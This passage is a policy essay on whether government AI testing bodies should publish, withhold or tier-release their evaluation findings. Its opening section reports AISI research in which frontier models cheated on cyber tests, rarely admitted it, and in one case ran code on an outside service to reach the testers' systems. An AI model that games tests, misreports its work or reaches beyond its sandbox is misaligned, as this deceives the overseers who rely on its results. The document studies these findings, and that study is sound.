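Supporters of openness also argue that more readers will find more mistakes. AI testing is a young field, and its methods can go wrong in unexpected ways. In July 2026 AISI published research on two such problems, which helps show how far the argument holds.

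The first piece of research was about cheating. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, by hacking within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted it as cheating when a model took a shortcut that was outside the task or against the rules. A model that cheats successfully can seem more capable than it is.

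AISI ran five models 475 times each and used another AI model to look for cheating in the records, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

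Other testers can use these findings to correct their own work. Asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning was also unreliable, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for the relevant step in 87% of its cheating cases. Testers who relied on either check now have a reason to review their old results.

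Readers can also judge how reliable the ranking is. With 475 runs per model, chance typically shifts the gap between two models by about two percentage points. GPT-5.4's 1.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore easily be luck. Its 6.3-point lead over Mythos Preview probably isn't, if the runs were independent. They may not have been, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. AISI reported its results by model and not by task, so readers can't check.

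Outsiders still can't verify AISI's most important claim, that as far as its staff know, no model has cheated successfully in its published capability results. AISI said its staff read through the transcripts behind those results, but nobody else has them. AISI also estimated how often its automated monitor missed cheating, but the text of its post doesn't give the estimate. Readers therefore know that the true cheating rates may be higher than reported, but not by how much.

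AISI disclosed an embarrassing episode. Its setup error had made one task impossible to solve, and a model that kept trying ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A body that kept its findings secret by default could easily have said nothing, and other testers would have had one less reason to check their own security.

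### Small budgets and low scores

The other problem makes models look weaker than they are. Testers limit how much work a model can do on each task, usually by capping the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of tokens before it finishes.

AISI had seen signs of this in March, when it ran tests with large token budgets with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which many criminals could afford.

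In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* revisited a trend the institute had already published. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. It measured a task's length by how long a skilled person would need. But it had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper.

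If the same ratio applied to the old estimate, the doubling time would fall to about three months (4.7 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.9). This is only a rough guide because the two trends cover different periods, but anyone who had planned around the old estimate could see why it was probably too slow.

The warning also reached people who don't read AISI's blog. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported it on 3 July and quoted AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI has since listed a free tool that keeps an evaluation running where the result is uncertain and stops it where it is already clear, which should make larger tests more affordable for others.

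AISI staff and colleagues describe the full method in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested models on subjects including software, mathematics and medicine, as well as hacking. The July blog post says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. Many published software tests already allow more than 1 million tokens, however, and the paper reports that when the researchers started from the upper end of the usual budgets, extra tokens added only 1.3 percentage points on one software benchmark and 0.3 on another. These results can both be right because they start from different budgets, but without the paper, a reader of the blog post might think that most published software scores were far too low.

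The paper also shows how generous the tests were. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a question, and a run generally counted as a success if any of them was right. In one version, the model learned after each answer whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. Because both results are published, readers can decide which version is closer to the use they care about.

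Outsiders cannot rerun the hacking tests, which are the most relevant to misuse. AISI's 71 short hacking tasks are private, and it tested a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied. Irregular saw a similar pattern on its own tasks, which makes AISI's finding more credible, but those tasks are also private.

AISI found the problem in its own tests in both cases, so the episodes are only modest evidence that outsiders will catch a government tester's mistakes. They are better evidence that publication spreads a correction from one tester to others. AISI had benefited from this too, since other researchers had reported cheating by AI models before it did its own study. The website of CAISI, the American center, also lists a research post on cheating in tests of AI agents.

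### Whether a summary is enough

The main objection to publishing by default is that the public can often get most of the benefit from a summary. For example, a hospital can learn that it should strengthen its network soon without reading a transcript of a simulated attack.

Scale AI kept the questions private in the chemistry benchmark it built with the American center, but its researchers still shared useful evidence about weak safeguards. They told FedScoop that models usually answered a question even after identifying that someone could misuse the answer. The models were also no more likely to refuse when they assessed the risk as high and the benefit as low.

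Supporters of openness reply that readers cannot verify a summary without knowing the methods behind it. If a government says only that a model completed 30% of its hacking tasks, the model may be weak, it may have run out of tokens, or it may have cheated on some of the tasks it passed. Small token budgets lower scores and successful cheating raises them, so a reader can't tell whether the model's true ability is higher or lower than the score suggests. In its March post, AISI asked evaluators to disclose their limits so that readers could "distinguish low model capability from overly-constrained evaluation settings".

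Summaries can also seem to contradict each other. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while AISI's comparison suggested a gap of about five months. The estimates probably differ because CAISI's score covered several fields and AISI looked only at cyber, but a reader without the published methods might conclude that one government had made a mistake.

The reply is convincing about the settings of a test, such as the token limit, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the checks for cheating, because these give an attacker very little help. AISI's research on budgets shows that a model can hack better with a larger budget, but anyone can discover that by letting a model run for longer.

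The case for publishing by default is weaker for the questions and transcripts from tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon. Outside experts would need them to verify the results, but they may also be the most dangerous material the testers have. Supporters of openness have to accept either a partial release here or a summary that the public can't fully check.

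## The case for keeping findings secret by default

A body that keeps its findings secret by default withholds each result unless someone can show that releasing it would be safe and useful. Its staff may still publish a good deal, but they don't have to give reasons for keeping a result secret.

Few people publicly defend keeping findings secret by default, probably because the officials who favour it rarely write for the public. The best arguments for it come from researchers writing about dangerous information more generally, and the best example of it in practice comes from Washington in 2026.

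One argument for secrecy by default is that an agency can later release a finding it wrongly withheld, but can't make a published finding secret again. Someone may still suffer from the delay.

Suppose a testing body has 100 findings. Publishing 99 of them would do £5 million of good each, or £495 million in total, and publishing the other would do £10 billion of harm. If a reviewer tries to hold back the harmful one, publishing what the reviewer clears does more good than harm on average only if the reviewer has less than a 5% chance of missing it. If the harmful finding would do only £500 million of harm, publishing everything would roughly break even without a reviewer. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for secrecy by default depends on a few findings being far worse than the rest and hard to recognise.

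### How a report can help an attacker

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom sorted the risks of spreading true information partly by the form the information takes. Four of his categories fit an AI evaluation. He wrote long before governments tested chatbots, so the last column of the table applies his ideas to a case he didn't discuss.

| Hazard | Meaning | Part of an evaluation report that could carry it |
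|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence | Transcripts with correct dangerous answers, or the answer key |
| Idea | A general idea that is enough for a capable person to work from | A statement that a model managed something nobody knew it could do |
| Attention | A pointer to the most potent ideas, even if they are already public | A ranking of the areas where models gave the most help |
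| Template | An example to copy, such as a way of organising work | An account of how testers divided a task between people, software and a model |

An editor can deal with most data hazards by cutting the transcripts and the answer key, but attention hazards are harder to remove. Bostrom reasoned that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker's first problem is deciding which to try. A burglar choosing among 200 houses on a street would benefit from a survey reporting that the back doors on the north side are weak, even if it gave no addresses. By the same reasoning, a finding can be harmful even if its contents are already on the internet, though some people argue otherwise, because it can direct an attacker to them.

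Testers are particularly likely to create this hazard because they study whatever worries them most. Bostrom observed that when defenders focus better on their greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions become more useful to an adversary.

A description of how a test was set up can be dangerous even if it contains no dangerous facts. A criminal group could read which tools the testers gave a model and when a human took over, then set up its own work the same way.

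Bostrom set out to catalogue the harms of information, not to argue for secrecy, and left the benefits for others to weigh. He also warned that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because an adversary may conclude that a hidden idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

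That warning counts more against selective secrecy than against secrecy by default. If a body publishes nineteen of its twenty results, people will wonder about the missing one, but they learn nothing from a withheld result when the body normally publishes none.

### When the result itself is the hazard

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, applied similar thinking to AI testing. The group included Jade Leung and Yoshua Bengio, who both later took up roles at AISI. They warned about four things that testers produce:

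- results, which can demonstrate a new means of attack
- test datasets, which other people can use to train their own models in the dangerous skill
- elicitation techniques, which can bring out the same abilities in similar models
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous so that they can study them

They compared some work of the last kind to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study it.

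The strongest argument for secrecy from Shevlane and colleagues is that publishing a result "could spur investment in new weapons programmes". They repeated a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A state considering using AI to develop a weapon doesn't know whether the idea will work, and it may decide not to spend the money. If a respected government tester announces that a model has done something similar, much of that doubt disappears.

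Redaction doesn't make these findings safe to publish. Even if officials remove the questions, the transcripts and the name of the model, the report still states the finding, which is what a weapons ministry wants to know. Publishing only a summary, as a compromise, would reveal the same finding.

A government tester's independence makes publishing its findings riskier, because it makes them more credible to every reader. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview helped customers, and any foreign defence ministry that read it, to take Anthropic's warning about the model seriously.

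Still, this is an argument from analogy. Shevlane and colleagues named no state that had started a weapons programme because of an AI evaluation. A result can change a government's plans only if it is surprising, and AI companies already advertise much of what their models can do. The argument is strong for the first demonstration of a new ability but much weaker for a gain of a few percentage points on a familiar test.

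Publication can also change how developers behave. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a developer who saw a rival's results before the rival's model was released might rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. They suggested that developers could tell each other only that a model had passed a high threshold of danger, and share details after its release. They also warned that developers could train models to pass a published test, which would make the models look safer without making them safer.

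Even so, they did not recommend secrecy by default. They asked testers to be careful with dangerous results but also wanted developers to consider reporting their evaluations to outsiders.

### What a test reveals about the people who wrote it

These arguments would apply equally to a university laboratory. Bodies that work with intelligence agencies have two further reasons for secrecy.

One argument for secrecy is that publishing tests based on classified knowledge of threats could reveal that knowledge. If a bank trained its guards with staged robberies, a thief who obtained the list of scenarios would learn which entrances the bank worries about and, by elimination, which ones it has never considered. Similarly, the questions in a government's hacking test reveal which attacks it fears, and the answer key reveals how much it knows.

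Even critics of government secrecy accept this point. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected to most of what the American government was doing, but she granted that a classified test stops adversaries from working out "which exploits the government can and can't detect". (An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to attack a system.)

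This argument is a stronger reason to keep the test secret than the findings. A government could keep every question secret and still publish an overall score, which would reveal little about the scenarios as long as it wasn't broken down by topic.

The other reason for secrecy is that facts that are harmless alone can be revealing together. Intelligence officials often call this the mosaic argument. Suppose a testing body advertises for a specialist in an obscure branch of chemistry, a defence laboratory books extra time on its equipment, and a company delays a model without explanation. Someone who noticed all three could guess what the testers had found.

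CAISI's own reports contain a mild example of how readers can infer withheld details. Its Kimi K3 report gives an average for American models without naming them, but its GLM-5.2 assessment names three American models. A reader who compares the two can make a reasonable guess at which models were in the average.

The mosaic argument holds that facts that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. An official could use it to withhold any fact, and outsiders can't test the claim because the other facts may be secret. The argument deserves weight only when an official can tell a cleared reviewer which facts would combine and what they would reveal.

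### The removed announcement of May 2026

The American government moved towards secrecy by default in about five weeks. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all five leading American developers were now giving the center early access. News had emerged a day earlier that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider an executive order on reviewing models before release.

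By 11 May the announcement was gone. Reuters found an error message at its address, and the link later led to CAISI's general website. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. The only explanation came a month later in a Wall Street Journal story, carried in Hindustan Times, in which unnamed people said that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed the order.

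The removed text contained no test results. The best security argument for removing it is that CAISI had disclosed that developers often hand over models with reduced safeguards or none, so foreign spies would know where to find unprotected models. But other websites had already copied the text, so removing it hid nothing. The removal also led to a news story, much as Bostrom's warning would suggest.

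### Executive Order 14409

Politico published a leaked draft of the executive order on 22 May. The version President Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft had a 90-day period. Trump ruled out any compulsory licence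 for releasing a model.

He did not mention CAISI in the order. Its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role.

The order is unclear about what power it gives the NSA's director. Trump told officials to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence reads, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter released by his office, took this to mean that the director decides when sharing is appropriate. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered.

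Mayer Brown's reading fits the grammar better, because officials "determine" only the threshold in the preceding sentence. The difference may not matter much in practice, since the NSA helps run the process and the results are likely to be classified whoever decides on sharing.

Trump's order neither required officials to inform the public nor forbade it. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so it can't be the reason officials are silent about chemical or biological testing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) noted in July that the order did not define "covered frontier model". Most details of the resulting framework are still secret, although a records lawsuit had produced 132 pages by mid-September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

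### The reported halt on publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally.

The newspaper attributed the instruction to "people familiar with the matter". The only official it quoted by name, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said the administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross's efforts to protect Americans.

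The story gave two explanations for the halt. One was national security, because models like Mythos had made officials more worried about cyber-attacks. The other was a dispute over control. Some officials believed Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing, and some were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

These accounts of officials' motives also come from unnamed people, and both explanations could be true, since someone who wants control of a testing programme may sincerely fear what it will disclose. But there is some written evidence of the dispute in a national security memorandum that the White House issued on 5 June. The newspaper noted that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

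The halt is the clearest case of a government choosing secrecy, but it is poor evidence that CAISI's reports were helping attackers, because nobody in the story identified a dangerous passage in anything CAISI had published.

The evidence that CAISI stopped publishing is stronger than the evidence for why it did. The Associated Press stated as fact in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), dated 8 November, that the center had "stopped publishing its research", and added that Congress had been asking why since August. CAISI was still publishing at least some work in July, when its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

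### What the center has published since

The center, now called CAISSI and reporting informally to a White House office, has continued to issue guidance. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations whose AI agents take serious actions without being told to. CAISSI helped write them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. So the Associated Press can't have meant that the center had stopped publishing altogether.

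On 24 November the center released draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and asked for comments by 22 February, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

Two other projects come closer to publishing results. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In October, Scale AI, rather than the government, released results for about 30 models on the chemistry test it had built with the center. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

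The center has continued to publish advice on how to test and respond to AI systems. None of its autumn documents is an assessment of a named model, so they are not evidence that it has resumed publishing such assessments after officials reportedly stopped the practice in June.

### Rivals who may find the same thing

One objection to secrecy is that rivals will discover the finding anyway. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, and a foreign intelligence agency can run many of the experiments that AISI runs. If it gets the same answer, secrecy has deprived defenders of a warning while barely hindering the attacker.

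Supporters of secrecy can reply that delaying leaks is still worthwhile. Bostrom similarly argued that a country can stay ahead in military research even though its discoveries eventually leak, as long as it keeps making new ones. He added that secrets might leak faster as the country's lead grows.

How long secrecy delays rediscovery depends on how many groups are looking. Suppose that each capable group has a 2% chance of finding a particular weakness in any month. If only one group is looking, the secret has an 89% chance of lasting six months (0.98⁶). If thirty groups are looking independently, the chance is about 3% (0.98¹⁸⁰). Secrecy is therefore most useful for findings that few people have the skill or equipment to reproduce.

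The case for secrecy also depends on how hard the discovery was. Shevlane and colleagues urged special caution about elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. Rivals are less likely to find those on their own. By contrast, AISI's staff needed only about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, so other skilled teams could probably do the same.

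A secret about cyber capabilities might last roughly five months. AISI found that an open-weight model did about as well on its hacking tasks as a closed model released five months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly the abilities of today's best closed model in about five months, whatever the testers publish. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but only if the people who maintain it know they should hurry.

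### Defenders outside the circle

The more serious objection is that secrecy also keeps findings from defenders. Hickok wrote that many cybersecurity professionals at American critical infrastructure companies would not learn how models scored on the classified tests. Even a model's developers might not find out if they had no security clearance.

Supporters of secrecy argue that defenders need the fix more than they need the finding. A driver with faulty brakes needs a new part but doesn't need to know how to make the brakes fail.

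The executive order provides some of the means to do this. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that would look for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. He also told CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, which could include the covered models themselves.

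The Congressional Research Service thought the clearinghouse could strengthen defences if its information was timely and specific enough to act on. But it noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could make those systems a target, a risk that a policy of secrecy can create by keeping findings in one place.

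The clearinghouse is also designed for flaws that a patch can fix. It helps much less with a finding such as AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, because thousands of organisations would have to spend money on better defences and would need to be told why. Officials could publish the warning and withhold the evidence, but a hospital manager would then have to choose between new security staff and new nurses with only an official's word to go on.

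## The case for releasing findings in tiers

Supporters of *tiered release* would give different parts of a finding to different audiences, or at different times, according to risk. For example, officials can warn hospitals without releasing the evidence behind the warning. Similarly, a school with a faulty lock can tell the locksmith immediately which door it is on, and tell parents after it is fixed.

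On this view, whether AISI should publish an evaluation depends on which part would be released, to whom and when. Some specialists support this approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records that participants wanted to share general insights widely and restrict detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. Some also wanted access to depend on people's security clearance or legal duties.

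The choice of default still matters under tiered release, because officials will be unsure about some parts of a finding and somebody has to decide what happens to those parts.

### One finding in five parts

Suppose a government body tests an unreleased AI model and finds that it can break into a popular hospital booking system without human help. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, but only after the testers give it an unusual combination of tools.

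| Part | What it contains | Who receives it at once | Who receives it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | An AI model can break into this booking system | The system's maker, the model's developer and the national cyber agency | Everyone, when hospitals can install a repair, or sooner if attacks begin |
| Score | 12 successes in 40 attempts, with the token limit and a comparison with human experts | The same three | Everyone, with the headline |
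| Elicitation method | The prompts and tools that produced the result | The model's developer and the cyber agency | Everyone gets the ordinary settings with the score; the unusual combination waits for a review after six months |
| Test items | The simulated booking systems and the answer key | Nobody outside the testing body | Vetted researchers, within three months; everyone gets one harmless example |
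| Transcripts | The full record of each attempt, including the 12 break-ins | The system's maker and the model's developer | Vetted researchers, after the repair; perhaps nobody else |

The maker of the booking system needs the transcripts first, because its engineers have to see how the model got in. They don't need to know how the testers got the model to perform at its best. The model's developer needs that information to strengthen the safeguards before release. A hospital needs the repair and a reason to install it quickly.

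Much of the information a sceptical scientist would ask for is fairly harmless. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. They ask for the number of test items, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in use, the number of runs and the performance of any human comparison group. They also ask what result would have shown the conclusion to be wrong. A testing body could usually provide this information without helping anyone make a weapon.

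Other items on the checklist are riskier to publish, such as a sample question with the model's answer. When a detail is too sensitive to print, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This works for a company's report, but if the institute is the author, someone else would have to write the statement.

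If just knowing that a model can do something would help an enemy, a tiered plan would restrict the headline finding too. The public might learn only that the body had tested a model for weapons risks and reported a concern to the developer.

### Telling the people who can fix it first

Computer security has long had a method, called *coordinated disclosure*, for releasing findings in stages. A researcher who finds a weakness first tells the people who can fix it, then publishes after they have had time to act.

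The method is harder to apply to AI. The obvious place to report a flaw in a booking system is the company that makes the system, but a model's general skill at breaking into computers threatens thousands of organisations, and no single company can remove the danger.

In June 2024 policy researchers proposed a process for this harder problem, the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It has four steps:

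1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder could be the model's developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports the ability privately to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to suitable defenders. For a biological risk, these might include the health department and companies that make DNA to order.
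4. The defenders check the evidence and prepare a response before the ability becomes public knowledge.

The researchers illustrate the process with an imaginary model that becomes much better at hacking partway through its training. Its developer tells the coordinator, who tells America's cyber security agency, CISA. Officials confirm the result while the developer tightens its own security. The developer and several agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in power stations and other essential services, and repair them. A year later a hostile state builds an equally capable model, attacks, and achieves very little.

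In the story, the defenders have a year in which nobody else has such a model. The researchers acknowledged that the process depends on attackers either not knowing about the ability or not having access to a model that has it. Private notice is therefore most promising for an unreleased model. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, attackers can download it and look for the ability themselves.

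President Trump's clearinghouse deals only with software flaws, whereas the coordinator would also handle reports about what a model can do, including in biology. The researchers interviewed 66 experts while designing the process. Such interviews can reveal gaps in it, but they can't show that officials would pass on reports quickly or keep them secret.

### Sorting reports by recipient

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second design, which puts less weight on timing and more on who receives each kind of information. It is intended for AI companies reporting on their own models.

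A company would first sort its information into three categories. Details of how it trains and uses its models would go only to the government. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive descriptions of safeguards and evidence of risks and harms, including test results and near misses. The company would send each recipient its share through secure channels, and the experts would advise both officials and developers on what to do.

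To receive reports, government bodies would need good information security, technical skill, the authority to act and enough independence to act impartially. Outside experts would need relevant knowledge, a talent for spotting how things could go wrong and the ability to protect secrets. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own.

This sorting protects trade secrets better than dangerous knowledge. A list of the hardware used in training would go only to officials, while evidence that a model could help with biological weapons would also go to rival companies and academics. Kolt and two of his co-authors did the work at Google DeepMind. That may help explain the attention to trade secrets, though any voluntary scheme would need companies to feel safe joining it.

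Kolt and colleagues offered a partial answer to the security problem. A company could send evidence of a dangerous ability to some government bodies and not others. It could also remove its name from reports to rivals and outside experts, although these readers might still identify the company from the tests described.

A government tester could borrow the method and sort by hazard instead. It might send a biological transcript to two specialists and a developer, and the average score to every developer. It would need to add a category for the public, because Kolt and colleagues listed only officials, developers and experts as recipients.

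### A committee, a public log and a review date

Neither of the 2024 designs gives much help to an outsider who thinks a finding should be public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a procedure that would. Navaie wrote it for AI safety research, but a body that tests for misuse could adopt most of it.

Navaie's procedure starts with four levels of release. Researchers publish material in full, publish it with dangerous details removed, share it only with vetted outsiders, or delay publication but announce that the material exists. In the hospital example, they could publish the score in full, publish the elicitation method with cuts, and let vetted researchers study the test items.

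Every restriction needs approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside specialist. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the specialist, but it still needs a named outside reviewer for any claim that a method makes a catastrophe less likely.

The committee must put five things in writing:

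- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether cuts or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which level of release applies
- a date or condition for reviewing the decision

The committee has grounds to refuse the restriction if any of the five is missing, so an official could not keep a transcript secret just by calling it "sensitive".

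The committee then records in a public log the kind of material withheld, the level of release, the review date and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a delay that has continued past its review date. A challenge goes to a new committee, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

Some of this would be awkward in government, where an intelligence officer may be unable to sign a public log. A careful reader of the entries could also infer from a sudden run of restrictions on one kind of biology test that the testers had found trouble there. Broader categories would reduce that risk but make the entries harder to challenge.

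Navaie describes his whole code of research practice as a proposal, "not a validated intervention". He tried its scoring system on eight published papers, and a second person scored three of them. This tested whether people could score research consistently, so it provides no evidence on whether a committee would make good decisions about dangerous material.

### Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more

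A committee still needs a way to judge the likely effect of a release. Shevlane and Dafoe provided one in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), after a dispute about the text-generating model GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed releasing the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the model. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when these arguments, which came from computer security, held in other fields.

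Publishing does less additional harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from each other.

Researchers sometimes also defend publishing a finding by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this excuse because every group could use it. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

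Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. That zone differs between parts of a publication, because a new idea is most useful to experts who had almost reached it, while working code helps people with much less skill.

In the hospital example, a foreign intelligence agency might need only the headline to start its own successful project, while inexperienced criminals would probably need the transcripts. Withholding the transcripts therefore protects well against the criminals but poorly against the agency.

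The same questions apply to defenders. A warning adds little if hospitals already know that their booking system is weak. Otherwise, its benefit depends on whether they understand it and how many people it prompts to work on a solution.

Finally, someone has to be able to fix the problem and get the fix to everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can often repair it for every visitor at once, but door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use, and there was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing them. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing such findings was normal in his own field, computer security.

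Shevlane and Dafoe's most extreme example was research on enriching uranium. Publishing it in the 1960s would have helped more countries build nuclear bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research helps security less than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits ordinary habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. A finding about hacking may be closer to the software case, since it may lead to a patch.

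Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, including economic growth and public control over research, which they said could outweigh a loss of security. A government tester would also have to weigh the value of letting voters see its work.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these questions can change a decision. Suppose a few attackers have found a flaw in a product and are using it to breach five organisations a day. A testing body finds the same flaw. If it says nothing, the maker will take 60 days to notice and fix the flaw.

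If the body publishes everything at once, more attackers learn about the flaw and breaches rise to 20 a day. But the publicity also makes the maker hurry, so the fix arrives in 20 days. A private warning might hurry the maker without informing more attackers.

| Choice | Breaches a day | Days until the fix | Total breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Publish everything | 20 | 20 | 400 |
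| Warn the maker privately; it acts fast | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Warn the maker privately; it acts slowly | 5 | 40 | 200 |

Publishing is worse than silence here only because so many attackers respond. At 15 breaches a day, publishing would lead to 300 breaches over 20 days, the same as silence. If most capable attackers already knew about the flaw and publication raised the rate only to 12 a day, the total would be 240, and publishing would be better.

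A private warning does best in the table, even if the maker takes 40 days. But that result partly depends on assuming that a private letter can make a company act as fast as public embarrassment can. If the maker ignored the letter and took the full 60 days, the private warning would achieve nothing. And if the maker took 40 days after a private warning but 20 after publication, publishing would be better as long as there were fewer than 10 breaches a day.

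The result changes if nobody can fix the flaw. If the rates stayed the same for a year, silence would lead to 1,825 breaches and publication to 7,300. A private warning would also lead to 1,825, because the maker could do nothing with it. Publication could still be worthwhile, but only if it persuaded enough organisations to stop using the product that the rate fell below five a day.

The example also simplifies by counting every breach as equally bad and by assuming that a fix reaches every organisation on the day it is ready, which is unrealistic for much of the software that hospitals and small firms use. A testing body wouldn't know the real numbers, but it could estimate whether publication was likely to double the number of attacks or multiply it by ten, and whether a fix would take weeks or years.

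### When a private warning leaks

Every recipient of a private warning could leak it. Kolt and colleagues noted that criminals might intercept a report or an intended recipient might misuse it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 87% with 200.

In the worked example, a quick fix limits the damage from a leak. If a private warning leaks on day 10 and the fix arrives on day 20, there are 50 breaches before the leak and 200 after it. The total of 250 is still fewer than with silence or immediate publication.

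If the same leak happens while a slow maker is taking 40 days, the total is 650, far worse than publishing at the start. In practice, the leak might make the maker hurry, but customers face the higher rate of attack without a warning until someone tells them. A body that warns people privately should therefore have a public notice ready to issue on the day of a leak.

### Who hears first

Private warnings tend to go to organisations that officials already know. A large bank has a security team and a contact at the cyber agency, but a village clinic may have neither and may stay exposed for weeks after the bank has protected itself.

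If a government applied Kolt and colleagues' qualifications to warnings as well as evidence, it would make this problem worse. Clinics need the warnings because they lack the excellent information security that the qualifications require. The rule that developers must contribute to receive findings would also exclude companies that refuse to join, and their customers would suffer for a decision they didn't make.

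Early access to findings also has commercial value. A company that learns about a rival's weak safeguards a month before the public could use that time to win over the rival's customers. Removing company names from reports would help only where recipients can't guess them.

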